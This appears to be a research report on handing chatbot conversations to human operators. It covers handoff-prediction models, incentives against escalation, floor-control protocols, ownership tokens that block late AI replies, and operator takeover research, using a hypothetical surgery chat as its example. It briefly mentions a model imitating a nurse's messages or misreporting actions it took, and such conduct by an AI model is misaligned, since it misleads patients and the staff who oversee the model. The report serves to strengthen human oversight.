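1. It represents the message by its words, their order and grammatical types, and a score for emotion, giving extra weight to rare words. Long messages with unusual words are harder for the chatbot or the customer to understand.
2. It compares the message with every earlier one, to detect repeated questions and repeated answers.
3. It combines the result with a running memory of the chat and produces a probability that the message is transferable.

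Since it uses only the current message and earlier ones, it could in principle run during a live chat.

Liu and colleagues also designed a new way to score such programs. Ordinary measures count a transfer one message early as a complete error, although a customer might not mind it. Their measure, Golden Transfer within Tolerance, compares each predicted transfer with the nearest correct one. If the two are *d* messages apart and the tolerance is *T*, the prediction scores exp(−*d*²/2*T*²). A prediction that is one message off scores 0.61 with a tolerance of one, 0.88 with two and 0.95 with three. The score for the chat is the average over all predictions. If a chat needs no transfer, the program scores 1 for predicting none and 0 for predicting any. It also scores 0 if it predicts none in a chat that needs one.

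Another setting can penalise late transfers more heavily if the customer's experience matters more, or early transfers more heavily if the operators' time does. This is the same choice as the balance between *F* and *H*. The main results use a setting of zero, which penalises late and early transfers equally.

| Measure (%) | Clothing: best rival | Clothing: DAMI | Makeup: best rival | Makeup: DAMI |
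|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 61.8 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 69.3 |
| Tolerance of one message | 66.4 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Tolerance of three messages | 81.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.1 |

F1 combines the share of transferable messages that a program finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. DAMI did best on every measure. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison with earlier messages, F1 fell by 3.5 points for clothing and 5.5 for makeup. Removing the emotion score lowered it by 1.1 and 3.6 points. Repetition was a better warning sign than emotion in these chats, perhaps because many customers receive a useless answer twice before they show annoyance.

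One chat from the test data shows why the timing matters. A customer asked several times how a "buy two, get one free" offer worked. The seventh message, from the chatbot, was a long, irrelevant list of promotions, which the experts marked as transferable. In the ninth message the customer did not understand how to place an order, and in the twelfth the customer asked whether any human was there. A person stepped in only after that. DAMI flagged the seventh message, while a rival program first reacted at the tenth.

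The tolerance measure does not fully reward this. It averages over the predictions a program makes, so once the program has predicted at least one transfer, the transferable messages it misses do not lower its score. A program that flagged only the twelfth message, where the customer asks for a human, would earn a perfect score for this chat. An organisation normally transfers a conversation once, and the customer cares most about how soon the first warning comes, so a measure of that delay would be more useful.

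These programs were much weaker than today's language models, which can probably recognise an irrelevant answer more reliably. But a model that notices trouble may still not ask for help. The household robot directed by a language model alone rarely asked for it.

### Adding ratings and labour costs

Two later papers tried to connect the prediction to what customers and companies care about. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) used 13,540 Taobao chats with real ratings to train and test one program that predicts both the transferable messages and the customer's final rating. The program estimated satisfaction only from the customer's messages, because chatbots rarely express dissatisfaction. Its F1 for transfers was 69.2% on the clothes chats and 65.9% on the makeup chats, compared with 66.7%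 and 61.1% for DAMI.

The paper also reports that chats in which the need for a handoff came later tended to receive lower ratings. Earlier transfers may make customers happier, but this finding does not show that they do, because it is based on when annotators judged a transfer was needed, not on when the company made one. A customer whose chat goes wrong near the end is annoyed when the rating form appears, whatever the company does about transfers. A fair test would randomly assign similar chats to earlier or later handoffs.

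*Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) added two components to the earlier programs. One estimates the user's state from the emotion in the messages so far, giving more weight to recent ones. The program is more likely to transfer the chat when that state is negative and less likely when it is positive. On the chats from the satisfaction study, this raised the score at a tolerance of one message from 75.8% to 79.8% for clothes and from 74.9% to 80.2% for makeup. Part of the gain for clothes reflects a low starting point, because the earlier program had scored 78.4% in its own paper.

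The other component is meant to make the program account for labour costs. Zhong and colleagues measured success by the share of all errors that were needless transfers. When they added the component to DAMI, that share fell from 59.0% to 53.4% on the clothing chats, while F1 stayed almost the same (67.3% and 67.5%). They describe this as a saving in labour, but every other error is a missed transfer, so the share of those must have risen from 41.0% to 46.6%. The program wasted less staff time but left more customers with a failing chatbot. Whether that was an improvement depends on *F*, which the calculation leaves out.

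The cost term is also odd because it counts every transfer the program predicts, including the necessary ones. Its printed formula has a minus sign that would reward transfers instead of discouraging them. This may be a misprint, although Zhong and colleagues also found that labour costs rose when they gave the term a large weight.

### Rewarding conversations kept from staff

An organisation can bias the decision without changing the model's training by rewarding a contact centre for each conversation that never reaches an operator. If the reward is 8, the centre loses that amount as well as the operator's time with each escalation, so the threshold in the first example rises from 0.25 to (6 + 8)/40 + 0.1 = 0.45. The centre then gains by leaving a conversation with the model even when the model has a 40% chance of failing and a person should take over.

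The bias is worse if others bear part of the cost of failures. If the centre bears only a quarter, it counts a failure that costs 40 as 10. Without the reward, its threshold for escalating would be 6/10 + 0.1 = 0.7. With the reward, it would be 14/10 + 0.1 = 1.5, and since no probability can exceed 1, the centre would do best never to escalate.

Harm can easily go unrecorded in the centre's accounts. A patient who receives bad advice bears most of the harm herself, and damage to a company's reputation may not appear in the budget of the department that runs its chatbot. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that customers blame the company more than the chatbot when things go wrong.

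The reward also depends on a count that includes failures among the successes. Operators took over in 104 of the 867 test calls from AT&T. A centre that counted all the others as handled by the system would report a rate of 88%, although the system dealt properly with only 67% of the calls. The difference consists of 73 callers who hung up and 108 for whom the system did the wrong thing. Charging the centre for each failure could correct the incentive, but only for failures that somebody discovers, and a caller whose request the system got wrong may not find out until the bill arrives.

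## How does the software decide whose message is sent?

When the nurse takes over from the model, whether or not the model asked for help, the software has to change who may write to the patient. Engineers call this problem floor control, and they worked on it for conference calls and emergency radio years before companies put language models into customer chats. Their solutions show which parts of a takeover the software can handle by recording who owns the conversation, and which parts need a stronger mechanism.

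### Conference calls and emergency radio

*The Binary Floor Control Protocol (BFCP)* (Camarillo, Drage and colleagues, 2021) is an internet standard for conferences that replaced an earlier version by Camarillo, Ott and Drage (2006). It defines a floor as a temporary permission to use something shared, such as an audio channel. A participant requests the floor from a server. The server numbers the request and reports that it is pending, then accepted with a place in the queue, then granted. The participant releases the floor when finished.

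A moderator, whom the standard calls the chair, can tell the server to give the floor to someone else. The server must revoke it from the current holder before granting it to the new one, so they never hold it at the same time. Someone can also request several floors together, for example to speak and to write on a shared whiteboard, and the server then grants all of them or none. A takeover also needs to transfer all channels or none, because the nurse gains little by taking the chat if the model can still send the patient text messages.

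BFCP has an important limitation here. Camarillo and colleagues point out that holding the floor does not stop other people from sending. The protocol records who has the right to send, but another part of the conference system has to enforce it.

The standards body 3GPP wrote a specification for "mission critical push to talk", an emergency radio service for police, fire crews and others that runs over mobile networks. In the version that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published in 2022, one member of a group normally talks while the rest listen. To talk, a user presses a button, and the device asks a server for the floor, meaning permission to talk. If nobody is talking, the server grants the floor and notifies everyone else that it is taken. If somebody is already talking, the server can refuse the request, queue it, or revoke the current talker's floor because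 the new request has a higher priority.

All speech reaches the listeners through this server, so the server can enforce its decisions. 3GPP's *6.3.4 Floor control server state transition diagram for general floor control operation* requires it to discard speech that arrives when no procedure allows it. Under the same document, when a user upgrades a group call to an emergency call during someone else's turn, the upgrade counts as a request for the floor. The server revokes the current talker's permission and puts the user who upgraded the call at the front of the queue.

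After revoking a talker's floor, the server keeps forwarding their speech for a grace period, which 3GPP's *11 Configurable parameters* sets at three seconds by default. The new talker gets the floor when the old one releases it or the grace period ends. Some groups instead use audio cut-in, which 3GPP's *6 MCPTT Service requirements specific to on-network use* describes as common in teams that escort VIPs. With audio cut-in, the latest person to press the button gets the floor immediately, with no grace period, and the interrupted talker has to request it again before speaking.

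A three-second delay gives a firefighter time to finish a sentence. In a chat, the same delay would let the model send a whole reply, so the operator's takeover should take effect immediately, as audio cut-in does.

Radios that cannot reach the network have no server, so the current talker's device decides who speaks next. This is a reasonable fallback for a fire crew, but it would be a bad design for a takeover, because the model's own software would decide whether the nurse could remove the model.

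### Owning a thread on Messenger

Messaging platforms use the same basic operations under other names. A business can connect several programs to its Facebook page, such as a marketing bot and an application where staff type replies. Meta's *Conversation Routing* uses the term "thread owner" for the application responsible for answering a particular person.

| Operation | Who starts it | What happens |
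|---|---|---|
| Pass | The current owner | Another application becomes the owner |
| Take | An application that the business allows to do this | That application becomes the owner |
| Request | An application that wants control | The primary application passes control or ignores the request |
| Release | The current owner | The thread becomes idle, and the default application may answer |

A pass suits an escalation, while a take suits a takeover, as in Meta's example of an operator who sees a marketing bot sending invalid responses and continues the conversation in its place. A request is much weaker because, according to Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference*, the primary application may ignore it. If the model runs in that application, the nurse must again ask the model's software for permission.

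The protection also requires the business to name a default application. Until it does, every connected application can answer the same message, and Meta blocks the take operation. So if a business connects two applications without naming a default, the operator and the model can both send messages.

An operator who replies from Meta's own inbox doesn't need to take control first, because sending the reply transfers it. An earlier version of Meta's *Conversation Routing* gave businesses a switch that let another application send a message without owning the thread and become its owner by doing so. Meta strongly recommended the switch only for applications in which people provide the support. In the surgery chat, turning it on for the model's application would let the model's late answer about coffee reach the patient and also take control back from the nurse.

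### Passing control or offering it

The customer-service company Zendesk compares its software to a telephone switchboard. In each conversation, every connected system, such as an AI model or the workspace where operators type, is active, pending or on standby. Only one can be active at a time, and Zendesk expects that one to respond.

The active system can give up control by passing it or offering it. If it passes control, the receiving system becomes active immediately. If it offers control, the receiving system becomes pending, and the original system stays active until the other accepts. Zendesk describes control as shared while the offer is open, and both systems receive every message.

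Suppose the model recognises that insulin is a problem and escalates, and a nurse becomes free 90 seconds later. If the model passed control when it escalated, the patient gets no answers for those 90 seconds, which might worry her, but the model can't tell her anything wrong. If it only offered control, it can keep her company and collect details the nurse will need, but it can also wrongly tell her that coffee is fine. Offering control seems better when the operator has to do something the model can't, such as approve a refund. When the model escalates because its own answers may be dangerous, it should pass control, or its software should restrict it to a few fixed messages until the nurse accepts.

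Sharing also creates a small risk on the nurse's side. If he writes to the patient before his system has accepted the offer, he and the model are both allowed to send, and the ownership record would not show that a collision between their messages is an error. His system should accept the offer before it sends his first message.

In both operations, the system that has control starts the transfer, so they suit escalations better than takeovers. Zendesk's product long reflected this. *Recipe* (Michael87, 2025), an October 2025 post on the company's community site, noted that operators could view a conversation while the AI model was still handling it, but that taking control was planned for a future release. The post offered a way to build the feature in the meantime.

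### Why an operator may want silence before speaking

In 2026 Meta also offered its own model, Meta Business Agent, for answering customers on WhatsApp. According to Meta, it becomes the primary responder once a business turns it on. Meta excludes health, finance, government and several other sectors, so a furniture shop could use it but a hospital could not.

According to *Webhooks*, by the messaging company 360dialog, the shop takes control by sending the customer a message. This is a sensible default because nobody has to remember to press a separate button, and ownership always changes with the operator's first message.

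But an operator often needs to read before writing. Suppose the model has promised a customer a delivery date, and the operator suspects the date is wrong. She needs perhaps 40 seconds to read the conversation and check the order. The model can still send messages during that time, so it may repeat the promise or take payment for express delivery.

Zernio's *Change who answers a conversation (handover)*, another company's guide to the same system, describes an explicit "take" command as a way to stop the model from replying while an operator reads the thread. But Meta accepts the command only from the business named as the escalation partner in the phone number's settings. Any other business has to send a message to take control.

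Operators without this command can send a short holding message, such as "I'm checking your order, one moment." This is often good practice anyway, because it lets the customer know that a person has joined. It works less well when the operator has not yet decided whether to step in, since she may find that the delivery date was right and that she interrupted for nothing. Emergency radio separates the right to stop someone talking from the right to talk. 3GPP requires that an authorised user can end someone else's permission to talk at any time, and the user does not have to request permission to talk first. A chat system could give every operator the same power, with a time limit so that a forgotten pause does not leave the customer waiting.

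Taking control by sending a message has another weakness, because software can send messages too. As 360dialog and Zernio describe it, any message from the business takes control. If the shop's stock system sends an automatic delivery update, that should stop the model from replying, just as an operator's message would. The customer's next question then goes to the business, where nobody may be waiting to read it.

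The shop's software might not notice when control changes. 360dialog's *Known limitations* states that a business cannot query who currently controls the conversation. The business has to infer this from events. Customers' messages arrive on one channel while the model has control and on another after the business has taken it. Some changes, such as a release of control, produce no event. Software that misses an event, or receives two in the wrong order, can misidentify who has control. On Messenger, an application can query who has control, but Meta gives the answer only to the application that has it and to the default application.

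### A late reply, second by second

A correct, up-to-date record of ownership does not stop a reply that is already in progress. The timeline below reconstructs the accident in the hospital chat. The nurse has already seen the word "insulin" and is typing when the patient asks about coffee. The last column shows a number that the server raises by one whenever the floor changes hands.

| Time | What happens | Owner | Number |
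|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The patient asks whether she may drink black coffee at six | Model | 7 |
| 1 s | The model's software checks that the model is the owner, and the model starts its reply | Model | 7 |
| 2 s | The model is still composing the reply, and the nurse finishes typing | Model | 7 |
| 3 s | The nurse takes over, and his message about insulin reaches the patient | Nurse | 8 |
| 4 s | "Yes, that's fine" reaches the server | Nurse | 8 |

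The check at one second correctly showed that the model owned the conversation, but this was no longer true by the time the reply was ready. A check when generation starts can only prevent replies that begin after the takeover. The longer a model takes to compose a reply, the more time there is for ownership to change, so this check offers the least protection with models that reason at length before they answer.

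Moving the check to the end helps, but a takeover can still happen between the check and the reply's arrival. Suppose the model finishes sooner, and its software checks with the server at 2.9 seconds. The server still lists the model as the owner, so the software sends the reply, which arrives at 3.1 seconds, just after the takeover. The check is safe only if the server that delivers messages performs it at the moment of delivery.

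That server could compare names and discard a reply from the model if the nurse owns the conversation. This works for the reply that arrives at four seconds, but it fails if the connection is slow and the nurse is quick. For example, he might tell the patient to drink only water until he has spoken to the anaesthetist, sort out the insulin, and hand the conversation back to the model after five minutes. If the old reply arrives one second later, the model is the owner again, so the names match and the server delivers "Yes, that's fine" to a patient who has been told to drink only water.

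A number solves this problem. The model's software attaches the current number to the reply when the model starts composing it, which in this case is 7. The takeover raised the number to 8, and the return of the floor raised it to 9. The server compares 7 with 9 and discards the reply. Such a number is an ownership token, and programmers who use the same technique to protect shared files call it a fencing token. If *t* is the number on a message and *T* is the current number, the server delivers the message only when

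*t* = *T*

and every transfer replaces *T* with *T* + 1. Since *T* never falls, a reply begun before a transfer can never match again, however late it arrives and whoever owns the conversation by then.

BFCP comes close to this. It numbers every request for the floor and uses the number to match later messages about that request, but it does not check the number against what a participant sends. Meta's documented request for sending a message together with a change of control also has no field for such a number. A business can add the check itself by routing everything from both the model and its staff through one program of its own, which compares the numbers before forwarding a message to the platform.

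### Making the token reliable

The guarantee holds only if the server handles transfers and deliveries one at a time, so that a takeover cannot happen between the comparison and the delivery. The model's software must also keep the original number when it resends a reply. Programs commonly retry when they receive no confirmation, and if the software attached the current number to each retry, the server would accept an outdated reply.

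A reply that the server accepts just before the takeover is still valid. If "Yes, that's fine" had arrived at 2.9 seconds, the patient would have seen it directly above the nurse's message, and the nurse would have written his message without seeing the reply. This order is less misleading because the answer appears under the question about coffee. But if the answer had been wrong, the token would not have stopped it. When a new reply appears above the nurse's message, his screen could briefly hold the message and show a prompt to confirm that he still wants to send it.

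The server also can't control what happens after it sends a message. A mobile network can delay a message from the model that the server accepted in time, and it may reach the patient's phone after the nurse's. Speech can also arrive late. When a talker's transmission times out, 3GPP requires the server to stop distributing that person's speech, except for speech already in its buffer. If the model were talking to the patient by telephone, the software would have to empty any such buffer at the takeover. It would also have to show the nurse where the model stopped, because a sentence cut short can mislead the patient as badly as one that arrives late. For example, the patient could misunderstand "Yes, that's fine" if the model was about to add "unless you take insulin".

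A model's actions can be late, as well as its messages. Meta says its agent can act in a business's own systems, for example by booking an appointment. If the hospital's model had begun to move the patient's operation to the afternoon, discarding its message would leave the booking changed and the patient unaware. The booking system should therefore check the token too. This is equivalent to BFCP's rule that a request for several floors succeeds or fails as a whole.

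Discarding the reply also leaves the coffee question unanswered. The software can show the nurse the rejected reply as a draft, which reminds him that the patient is waiting and lets him decide whether the reply was right.

The server could avoid discarding anything by holding the nurse's message until the model had finished, much as emergency radio normally lets one person finish talking before another can start. The messages would then appear in a sensible order. But the patient would still receive one more answer from the model, even though the nurse took over because he no longer trusted its answers.

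### Three more ways for the wrong message to get through

A token protects against late replies only if the software has transferred the floor and applies the check to every automated sender. If either condition fails, three other faults can arise. The platforms' documentation shows how each could happen but gives no figures on how often.

The simplest mistake is to pause one automated sender and forget another. Meta expects a business to connect separate applications for marketing, sales and customer care. A hospital might have a chatbot and a program that sends reminders before surgery. The nurse pauses the chatbot and telephones the anaesthetist about the patient's insulin. During the call, the reminder program sends, "Please take your evening medicines as usual." Nobody thought to stop it because it had never had a conversation with the patient. The remedy is to attach control to the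 conversation instead of the chatbot. Every program would then need the current token to write to this patient, and a reminder that failed the check would go to the nurse for approval.

It is also easy to assign a conversation to an operator without stopping the model from replying. Contact centres record who is responsible for a case to distribute and measure work. At Zendesk, the person assigned to a case is a field on the ticket, while the active system is a property of the conversation. Zendesk's pass operation can set both in the same request, but a company's own software may set only the assignee. The nurse's name then appears on the case and his manager's screen shows that a person is dealing with it, but the model keeps answering. The reverse can also happen, with the model silent and nobody assigned. The safest design makes assignment and transfer a single step that succeeds or fails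 as a whole, or at least shows the operator who is assigned and who is replying side by side.

The software can also mistake the operator's message for the user's. A model on standby may receive a copy of everything in the conversation so that it has the history if it regains control. According to 360dialog, Meta's system for WhatsApp delivers customers' messages and copies of the model's own replies on the same channel while the model has control. It puts them in separate lists and tags the copies to show that the model wrote them. A program that reads the text but ignores the list and the tag cannot tell who wrote each message.

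In the surgery chat, such a program might pass the nurse's message to the model as if it were the patient's. The model would then treat "I'll ask the anaesthetist whether you should skip tonight's dose" as a message that needs an answer, and reply to it. The usual format for presenting a conversation to a language model makes this mistake more likely, because it commonly labels each message as either the user's or the assistant's and has no label for a third person. If the software labels the nurse's words as the assistant's, the model may treat his promise to consult the anaesthetist as its own. It is better to name the speaker in the text, for example by starting the message with "Nurse, to patient".

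Meta warns businesses about a related error, in which an application responds to the message copies it receives on standby. The application should wait to respond until it receives notice that it has control. With Meta Business Agent, this error would be serious because the mistaken answer would itself take control from the model.

### Telling the user who is speaking

In emergency radio, when the server grants a request for the floor, the new talker hears a tone and the other members' devices receive a message that the floor is taken. The message identifies the talker unless they have asked for privacy. 3GPP also requires a way to tell people that someone has overridden their transmission.

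Chat platforms handle this more loosely. In Meta's example of a pass, the departing application sends the user an ordinary message, "Let me transfer you to our live agent", and the same request then transfers control. Combining the two prevents a program from announcing a transfer and then failing to ask for one. It cannot ensure that a person is there to receive the conversation. Meta's example of a release even uses the same sentence, although a release returns the conversation to the default application, which may be another bot. (False notices of this kind do most harm in a crisis conversation.)

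The wording should therefore match the state the software has recorded. When the model has only offered control, it can truthfully write that it has asked for a nurse. "You are now talking to a nurse" becomes true when the nurse accepts, so the server should send that notice at the same moment it changes the owner. In a takeover, the nurse's first message can serve as the notice if it says who he is and that the assistant has stopped answering.

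A single notice scrolls out of sight, and a patient who returns to the chat an hour later may never see it, so a label on every message works better. The server can create these labels from the ownership record by marking each message with the party that held the token under which it was sent. This is more reliable than having the model identify itself in its text, since a model that has read the nurse's messages could imitate them. Tags such as the one 360dialog describes contain the necessary information, but they are meant for the business's software, and somebody still has to turn them into words on the user's screen.

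Labels would have only partly helped the surgery patient. If "Yes, that's fine" had appeared under the nurse's message labeled "Assistant", the patient would have known the nurse had not written it. But she could still have read it as the assistant's opinion on skipping her insulin. The message would also have had to quote the question it was answering to rule out that reading.

A label also becomes harder to word when the nurse sends text that the model drafted. "Nurse" correctly identifies who sent the message and can answer questions about it, but the patient will probably assume the nurse also wrote it. "Nurse, with AI assistance" is more complete, but if it appears on every message, including those the nurse wrote himself, it no longer helps the patient tell which advice came from a person's own judgement.

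## What does the operator need in order to take over well?

Software can give the nurse control of the conversation instantly, but he still has to work out what the patient has asked, what the model has told her, and what she may already have done in response. Most research on this problem comes from factories, aircraft and cars, where people supervise machines and occasionally have to take over from them.

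### Why watching is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who only monitor a process tend to take it over badly. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who has to check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. But a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

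A person who only monitors the system also lacks a feel for the current situation. People who run a plant by hand keep predictions and provisional decisions in mind, and these take time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to see what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

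Monitoring is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. Requiring a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

A nurse who answered patients' questions himself all day would know which ones tend to hide a danger. If he only sees the chats that go wrong, he gets less practice and harder cases. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. A hospital could similarly give each nurse some ordinary chats to answer without the model.

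In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. They then examined how people performed after it failed, and measured their situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what it implies for what comes next. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People's awareness depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information was the most likely cause of low awareness.

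Showing the nurse every message is therefore not enough. He can read a whole chat without considering how he would have answered, and may have to start thinking about that when he takes over.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, mostly in simulators. Takeover time, measured from a request or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering, averaged 2.72 seconds. The means for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

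| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time before the danger | 1.35 s longer |
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| The driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 s longer |
| The car requests a takeover, instead of leaving the driver to notice | 0.58 s shorter |
| The driver has already taken over once | 1.00 s shorter |
| The request uses sound or vibration, not only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |

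The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. But if it also applies to live chat, a sound would alert a nurse with several chats open faster than a red label on one of them would.

Most of these studies gave drivers an urgent reason to act. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure. Their 26 drivers rode in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and took control when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and 6.1 for those who were reading, although the slowest response came from someone who was only monitoring. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers should allow for this whole range instead of the average.

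These figures record when drivers took back the controls, which can be well before they understand the situation. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis measured how long takeovers took, not how well drivers handled them. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off and found they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites another study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

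Steady steering shows that the driver can control the car, but not that they know why the automation disengaged.

### A chat without a crash deadline

The nurse is usually in an easier position than the driver, partly because a chat can normally stop for a minute. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can shut down with little loss from those they have to keep running, such as an aircraft in flight. She also suggested that operators could "buy time" with well-practised responses, and a short holding message does this. The nurse also has a written record, whereas a driver who looks up from a newspaper cannot replay the last minute of traffic.

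Reading that record takes time. At 240 words a minute, the nurse needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word chat. The patient may also have a deadline, such as her evening injection. He should therefore deal with the possible harm before he catches up on the rest. If a delay is safe, for example, he could ask her not to take tonight's dose until he has checked.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, concluded that drivers take over better when given somewhat more time than they are predicted to need, but worse when given far too much. An early request can look like a false alarm. An operator could similarly ignore a warning about a chat that still seems to be going well, especially if the warning gives no reason.

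Measuring how quickly contact centre staff send a first message is much like measuring how quickly a driver puts their hands back on the wheel. The nurse can write "I'm taking over from the assistant" two seconds after opening the chat, without reading any of it. The time until he first gives correct advice about the insulin would be more informative, though harder to measure.

### An operator who steps in and out

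In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) tested repeated short takeovers in spoken conversation. Their system, an animated Japanese-speaking character, encouraged people to talk by reacting, repeating a word or asking a simple question. A remote operator could watch and hear the user and read an automatic transcript. The operator could click a microphone button to speak through the character in a disguised voice, then click it again to return control to the program.

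In pilot tests, operators could step in whenever they thought the conversation was failing. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than the fully automatic version. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unused to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when to step in. Organisations that rely on staff to notice trouble should therefore not assume they will act on it.

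The researchers then added prompts. The screen asked the operator to take over, and gave the reason, when any of these things happened:

- the user was silent for more than four seconds
- the user gave two very short replies in a row
- the program gave three stock responses in a row
- none of the program's last four responses showed emotion or asked a follow-up question

In the main experiment, three groups of 20 students had eight-minute conversations. One group spoke to the automatic system, another to a human operator throughout, and the third to the mixed system, whose operator could step in only after a prompt. Users rated the human operator highest on every measure. The mixed system scored higher on average than the automatic one, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest in the user. The mixed system seemed to help mainly by reducing the number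 of very low ratings.

The operator took over a median of 4.5 times per conversation and spoke for about three seconds each time. Four students never experienced a takeover. Of the 16 who did, 12 agreed that the takeovers had improved the conversation and three disagreed. Ten thought the timing was appropriate and four did not.

Students in the mixed group knew that a person was listening, which might have raised their ratings for empathy and interest even without a takeover. They all had the same operator, who knew the experiment's purpose. Kawai and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the number of takeovers and the ratings, and concluded that frequency mattered little. But the prompts appeared when a conversation was going badly, so the weak relationship could also mean that takeovers partly improved those conversations.

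### One operator, several conversations

The operator in this experiment spoke for an average of only 18.5 seconds per session, about 4% of the time. But the operator had listened to the whole conversation, which may be why a three-second remark was enough. The short speaking time therefore doesn't show that one person could look after 25 conversations.

The number of conversations an operator can handle is also limited by clashes, when two or more need attention at once. Suppose each conversation needs the operator a fifth of the time, at random moments. Five conversations would then fill the operator's time on average, but they would clash 26% of the time, and 33% of the time none would need attention. With three conversations, clashes would fall to 10%. In practice, clashes would be more common, because a user who has to wait still needs help a minute later.

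*Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make switching easier at an aquarium in Osaka. One operator served two booths, each with a pair of robots that asked visitors about the animals and then recommended a souvenir. When the operator chose to step in, the robots first spoke to each other. One might mention that the visitor liked white tigers and ask the other to suggest a suitable present. Hearing this exchange gave the operator the necessary background and an obvious first thing to say, and the operator then answered through the second robot.

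Among 391 participants over 13 days, satisfaction was higher when the operator made the recommendation than when the robots made it alone. Both versions included the exchange between the robots, so the result shows the value of the operator but does not test whether the introduction helped. The robots' own recommendations followed a fixed template, and a current language model would probably do better.

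Still, the visitor can hear the introduction and correct it, which isn't possible with a private summary. In an escalation, the model could use its last message to tell the patient it is passing on that she asked about coffee and takes insulin in the evening. If she also takes it in the morning, she can tell the nurse. In a takeover the model has to stop writing, so the nurse would have to give this summary himself.

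Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*, used GPT-4 to sell smartphones and to teach. They compared conversations in which an operator wrote everything with conversations in which the model wrote half. Users rated the shared version higher on four of five measures in sales and eight of ten in teaching. This suggests that a conversation need not suffer when an operator and a model share the writing. However, the experiment only simulated the division of labour, and no operator handled several conversations at once, so it does not show what happens when an operator leaves one chat mid-thought to take over another.

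### What the model should hand over

The surgery chat suggests five things that a handoff should contain.

| Item | In the surgery chat | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the transfer | The patient has to fast and takes insulin in the evening | The nurse answers the question about coffee first |
| Summary | Arrival time settled, coffee question still open | He spends minutes finding out what she still needs |
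| Promises and advice | The exact time after which the model told her not to eat | He gives a different time, and she doesn't know which to follow |
| Actions taken | Any booking the model has changed | He changes it again, or never learns of it |
| Full transcript | Every message, with its sender | He cannot check the summary |

The reason should come first so the nurse knows what to look for in the rest. The list of actions should come from the booking system's own records, since a model can report a change that never went through. Advice is safest in the model's exact words, because a paraphrase could soften "you must not eat after midnight" into "we discussed fasting".

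Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover*, studied what people choose to pass on when they hand over a conversation. Two operators spoke to users through the same animated character, swapping places every two minutes during ten-minute conversations and handing each other notes on paper. Each pair of operators served ten users, who chatted, planned a trip to Slovenia and shopped for a vacuum cleaner. The study collected 60 conversations, with 240 swaps in total.

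The operators received no instructions about the notes, but most came to write down who had said what and draw arrows from each remark to its response. In the trip and vacuum cleaner tasks, they also recorded labelled facts, such as the budget or length of stay. The notes contained about 3% as many characters as the speech in those tasks, and 6% in casual chat. But these operators had spoken to the same user only a few minutes earlier, so a nurse who is new to a conversation would need more.

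An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that the final lines of a dialogue helped a newcomer most. That makes sense if the aim is to continue smoothly, but in the surgery chat, an operator who continued from the question about coffee would miss the insulin.

Mochizuki and colleagues also tested how well readers understood conversations condensed by GPT-4. At 20%, 30% and 40% of the original length, readers understood about 50%, 60% and 70% of the content, respectively. The best format was a shortened dialogue built from linked remarks, such as questions and their answers. It cut mental effort to between 40% and 50% of that needed for the full transcript, while ordinary prose summaries reduced it less.

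Halving the effort greatly helps an operator with several chats open. How much the loss matters depends on what the summary leaves out, which an average cannot show. The model never responded to the patient's remark about insulin, so a summary built from questions and answers could easily omit it. A model that missed the importance of a remark during the chat may also miss it when summarising. Newer models probably summarise better than GPT-4, but a separate check would still help, such as a program that copies every mention of a medicine into the handoff word for word. Each line of the summary should also link to the message it came from.

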